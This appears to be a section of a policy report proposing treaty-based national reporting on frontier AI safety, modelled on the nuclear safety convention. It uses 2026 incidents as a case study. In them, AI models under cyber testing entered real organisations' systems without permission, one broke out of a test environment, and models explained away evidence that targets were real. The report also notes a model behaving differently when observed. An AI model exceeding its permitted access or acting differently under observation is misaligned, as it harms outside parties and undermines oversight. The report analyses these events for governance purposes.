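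Weak tests are a bigger problem for a treaty that sets limits than for one that only requires reports. An institute that wanted to pause work at a company with billions of dollars at stake would have to defend its test results against that company's objections. A government that only had to report could describe its tests, their results and what the tests left out. Nuclear reviewers have never certified a reactor, but they can ask for an estimate of how likely an accident is, based on decades of data about pumps, pipes and generators. AI reviewers would have no comparable figure, so a government could more easily fill its report with descriptions of procedures.

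### A three-year cycle and a technology that changes in months

Speed is the hardest problem for the nuclear model. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI model to beat the UK AI Security Institute's small and weakly defended test network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, which the institute published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra access. But an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded on this network.

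The change took less than eight months, about the time between the deadline for nuclear safety reports and the Review Meeting. If AI reporting had followed the latest nuclear timetable, governments would have submitted their reports in September 2025, before any model had beaten even the small network, and discussed them in April 2026. A description of a country's defences against AI attacks could have been out of date before anyone reviewed it, and the next reports would not be due until about August 2028.

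Climate pledges are slower still, since countries make them every five years. A national target for AI risk in 2035 would be mostly guesswork. A framework convention might not help much either, because protocols take time. The Montreal Protocol came two years after the 1985 ozone convention, and the Kyoto Protocol came five years after the climate convention and did not take effect until 2005. RSIS (2023), a research institute in Singapore, argued that AI regulation need not take the decades that nuclear regulation took, but even a few years would be a long time at the current pace of AI development.

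Holding the same review every six months would not solve the problem. Small regulators already struggle to write a report every three years, and reviewers need time to read and question the reports. But some of the most important information changes slowly. A regulator that has no legal power to stop the release of a dangerous model will probably still have none a year later unless parliament acts. The same goes for who appoints its head and whether it can inspect a company without permission. A report every two or three years could cover these subjects well.

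Governments would need to hear about a dangerous new ability sooner than that. A separate 1986 treaty on early notification covers urgent nuclear warnings, and the IAEA runs an emergency centre that passes on information during a crisis. An AI agreement would need a similar channel, and governments would have to decide in advance what to report through it. A nuclear accident is usually recognisable as an emergency, but a test result like the one in December harms nobody by itself, so a government could easily decide it was not worth a warning.

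## Drafting reporting guidelines for frontier AI

Reporting guidelines for frontier AI would need treaty duties to refer to, and no global treaty yet contains suitable ones. The four duties below and their report items were written for this report to illustrate how a drafter might apply the nuclear method to frontier AI. No government has proposed them.

### Four duties to report on

Each draft duty follows an article of the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

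1. Regulator (from Article 8(2)): Each party shall give a public body the powers, money and staff to oversee frontier AI developers, and shall take the appropriate steps to separate its safety decisions from the work of bodies that promote, buy or use AI.
2. Responsibility (from Article 9): Each party shall ensure that the developer of a frontier model has the prime responsibility for its safety, and shall take the appropriate steps to ensure that the developer meets it.
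3. Assessment (from Article 14(1)): Each party shall take the appropriate steps to ensure that developers assess the safety of a frontier model before anyone uses it, including their own staff, and again during its use.
4. Incidents (from Article 19(6)): Each party shall take the appropriate steps to ensure that developers report incidents significant to safety to the regulator in a timely manner.

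The first duty goes further than Article 8(2) of the Convention, which requires only that the regulator's functions be separate from those of bodies that promote or use nuclear energy. Article 8(1) already requires states to have a nuclear regulator, but many states have no such body for AI. The draft includes "buy" because a defence ministry that relies on a company's models has a reason to want the next one quickly.

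The second duty is harder to apply than Article 9, which gives responsibility to the licence holder, who is known in advance. Without licences, an AI treaty would have to define who counts as a developer, probably by training compute at first.

### The report items

In the table, "carries over" means that a drafter could copy the nuclear item with little more than a change of nouns.

| Duty | Suggested report item | Compared with the nuclear guidelines |
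|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Its place in government and the bodies it reports to | Carries over |
| Regulator | How it makes safety decisions independently, and any occasion when a minister overruled it or dismissed its head | Changes: the nuclear item covers arrangements, not events |
| Regulator | Government contracts with the developers it oversees, and investments in them | No equivalent |
| Regulator | If there is no regulator, the nearest body and the powers it lacks | No equivalent |
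| Responsibility | The legal wording that makes the developer responsible | Carries over |
| Responsibility | How the regulator checks that the developer meets its responsibility | Carries over |
| Responsibility | How the developer supervises outside testers and other contractors | Changes: the nuclear guidelines cover contractors under other articles |
| Responsibility | Who is responsible after another company alters the model, or after the developer lets anyone download it | No equivalent |
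| Assessment | Legal requirements for assessments, and the regulator's review of them | Carries over |
| Assessment | Main results for each model, before internal use and before release | Changes: replaces results for each plant |
| Assessment | Events that require a new assessment, such as giving the model new tools | Changes: many nuclear plants have a full review every ten years |
| Assessment | Evidence on whether the model behaves differently under observation | No equivalent |
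| Incidents | Criteria and deadlines for reporting incidents and near misses | Carries over |
| Incidents | Number of incidents since the last report | Carries over |
| Incidents | How developers and the regulator publish incidents | Carries over |
| Incidents | Severity on an international scale | Cannot carry over yet: AI has no widely accepted counterpart to the nuclear INES scale |

The items that carry over from the nuclear guidelines mostly concern law and organisation. Those with no nuclear equivalent come from AI technology itself or from the way companies sell it. For example, a model might perform better because an inspector is watching, whereas a pump would not. The AI developer Anthropic found that one of its models was more likely to admit that its actions might have caused harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

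### The 2026 testing incidents

Testing a list like this against real events can reveal gaps. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had entered the computer systems of real organisations during security tests. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets in a closed environment. An outside company, Irregular, ran or supplied the tests, and mistakes in the set-up left the models connected to the internet.

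Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three cases the company found, and Anthropic reported a fourth in September. The other dates come from CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* and Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026).

| Incidents | When they happened | When the developer learned of them | When the public learned of them |
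|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three | From April 2026 | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth | January 2026 | August | September |
| Meta, one | Not stated | Not stated | 5 August |
| Google, three | May 2026 | Late July, according to Irregular | 18 September, after a newspaper report |

All three developers are American, so under the draft duties the United States would have had to report on these events. Its answer on criteria and deadlines would have been complicated, because Congress has passed no law on frontier AI transparency and incident reporting, but AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as states that have.

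California's law, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Mission Local) that a state official told an August hearing the incident "did not meet the threshold". OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

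If the state applied the same threshold to the other cases, an American report could truthfully list zero reportable incidents for a year in which models from four leading developers entered other organisations' systems.

The draft item on numbers would not have prevented this, because it leaves the definition to each country. Nuclear regulators avoid part of the problem by counting events that harmed nobody but came closer than usual to an accident. An AI definition could also cover any case in which a model being run by its developer or a tester enters a computer system without the owner's permission or acts against real people without their consent, even if nobody can show damage.

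The owner's permission is a better test than the developer's instructions. None of Anthropic's prompts specified which systems were in bounds, so the company could have argued that its models had broken no rule. Limiting the definition to models that a developer or tester is running also excludes crimes that customers commit with released models. Those crimes are probably far more numerous and need a separate count.

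### Who knew, and when

For months, nobody seems to have known about the incidents at Anthropic. The company had the records of its tests, but began searching them for incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure. Irregular did not know that the machines had internet access. By the time Anthropic published its account, it had reached two of the three organisations affected by the first incidents, and neither had noticed anything. A regulator that relied on complaints from victims would not have learned of these incidents.

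The British government, by contrast, could have described an incident first-hand. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had found Anthropic and OpenAI models taking unauthorised action against real people and organisations during the institute's own tests. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and it contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it.

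But the institute would also have been reporting on its own test. Because American companies had made the models, both countries might have counted the same incident. Under a simple rule, the country where the test took place would count the incident, and the developer's country would refer to that entry.

Timing would have been the biggest weakness. If an AI treaty had followed the latest nuclear timetable, the first reports to cover these incidents would have been due in about August 2028. Governments would have discussed the reports in April 2029, about three years after most of the incidents happened.

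Even with a better-timed deadline of 1 September 2026, a government relying on public statements would have reported Anthropic's first three incidents and Meta's one, but missed Anthropic's fourth and all three of Google's.

It would also have repeated an explanation that Anthropic was about to withdraw. In July the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values or judgement, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In September Anthropic said it should not have based such strong claims on the models' written reasoning. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real.

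The advantage of a slow report is that it can explain the cause better. A report in 2028 could also draw on the investigation that Anthropic has asked METR, an independent evaluator, to carry out. This is a reason to have both a quick notice and a later report, since neither can replace the other.

The exercise suggests four additions to the draft items:

- the dates on which each incident happened, the developer discovered it, and the developer told the regulator and the organisations affected;
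- how the developer searched for incidents, and how much of its testing the search covered;
- any later change to the developer's explanation, with the reason;
- how developers and outside testers keep dangerous tests from affecting real systems.

The last belongs under assessment. The third duty requires developers to assess a model before anyone uses it, but in these cases the assessment itself caused the damage. Nuclear regulators learned about this risk from Chernobyl, where a reactor exploded during a safety test.

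### What companies already report

A drafter could build on templates that governments and international organisations have already written for companies. Three are especially relevant: SB 53, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the reporting framework that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs for the G7's Hiroshima Process.

| Feature | SB 53 | EU code of practice | OECD framework |
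|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding in California | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with binding duties in the AI Act | Voluntary |
| Main reader | The public, with some parts for the state government only | The EU's AI Office | The public |
| Regular content | Safety framework, a report on each new model, and summaries of risks from internal use | Safety framework and a report on each model | Answers to a common questionnaire |
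| Incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm | No separate reports on incidents |

Like the nuclear guidelines, SB 53 prescribes no particular standard. According to a California State Assembly bill analysis, it "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks, which the analysis describes as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers must also explain how they use national and international standards, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley. But a developer with a weak approach can presumably comply by describing it accurately.

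The law is more demanding about timing. Every three months, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. The text quoted in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* also lets the developer specify "another reasonable schedule".

A national report could draw on these company reports and refer to them instead of repeating them. But they can't replace a national report, because they contain only the developer's account. The nuclear guidelines recommend separating what the company did from what the regulator did, and the AI templates don't cover what the regulator did. A foreign reviewer would want to know how many of the Californian summaries officials had read, what questions they had asked, and whether any developer had changed its plans as a result.

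California's Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. There are so few frontier developers that readers may be able to guess which company a summary describes, and a summary vague enough to prevent this would be of little use to reviewers.

California's experience will matter to anyone drafting an international version. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how the state carries out the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. One lesson already clear from the dispute over OpenAI's incident is to test a reporting threshold on realistic cases before writing it into law.

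### Whether states report to one another

As of December 2026, no group of states appears to have a regular system for reporting to one another on how they oversee frontier AI safety. The World Internet Conference surveyed the efforts of governments and international organisations up to November 2025 and listed UN resolutions, regional strategies, summit declarations and codes of conduct, but no such system. It concluded that the world still lacks an agile and coordinated way to respond to AI risks.

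Three existing arrangements come fairly close:

- The Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights requires each party to report to the others within two years of joining, and periodically after that. This is a real reporting duty between states, but its subject is human rights, democracy and the rule of law more than frontier safety.
- Government institutes share technical work. The British and American ones jointly evaluated OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Scholefield and colleagues. Their reports were about models, not about how either government supervised the companies.
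- The *International AI Safety Report*, first published in January 2025, had contributors from 33 countries. It reviews the science and does not ask any country to account for its own arrangements.

The Council of Europe's AI treaty may be the easiest place to begin. Its parties have to settle the format of their reports anyway, and they could include a voluntary chapter on frontier AI, much as the nuclear guidelines invite countries to report on reactors that the Convention does not cover. But China is not a party, so the chapter would leave out one of the countries that matter most.

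### Timing, membership and numbers

The first choice is whether governments should report on a fixed cycle or after particular events. The 2026 incidents suggest doing both. A full report every two years could cover laws, powers, staff and the results of assessments. Between reports, a government could send other governments a short notice within 15 days of its regulator learning of a serious incident, and a fuller account of the cause within about six months. With a similar 15-day deadline for developers, the American regulator would have known about Google's incidents by mid-August and other governments by the end of that month, whereas the public learned of them on 18 September.

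Choosing what triggers a notice is difficult. California's threshold was too high to cover the OpenAI case, but a very low one would produce more notices than the regulator could review. When Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million test and training records, an automatic scan flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review. The review found the four known incidents and no others as serious. A rule that required a notice for every sign of internet access would have produced millions of notices, almost all about unimportant events. A confirmed entry into someone else's system is a much better trigger. The notice should leave out technical details that would help others repeat the attack.

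The second choice is whether every state should report or only those with frontier developers. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, every party reports, and those without plants write much less. This approach suits AI well, because a model could enter an organisation's system in any country, and the company running the test could also be anywhere. Requiring reports only from states with developers would save work, and a small state with no AI companies has little to say about supervising them. But it could report on its emergency contacts, any testing on its territory and any incidents that affected its organisations. It would also gain the right to question the states that do have developers, which is probably the main reason it would join.

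The last choice is between descriptions and common metrics. Descriptions are easier to agree on, and the nuclear guidelines still rely on them almost entirely. Test scores would be hard to compare between countries, but some simpler figures would work better:

- the number of technical staff at the regulator;
- the number of incidents, using the shared definition;
- the time from each incident to its discovery;
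- the time from discovery to telling the organisation affected.

Anthropic's published dates show how the last two would work. The company began telling the affected organisations only three days after it identified the first three incidents. But it took about seven months to discover the one from January, so detection was a much bigger weakness than notification.

These figures can mislead, because a developer that never searches its records will report no incidents and no delays. Each country should therefore also report how many test runs its developers checked. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and still missed some with internet access, including the one that contained the January incident. Reviewers should ask more questions when a developer reports few incidents but checked only a few hundred runs.
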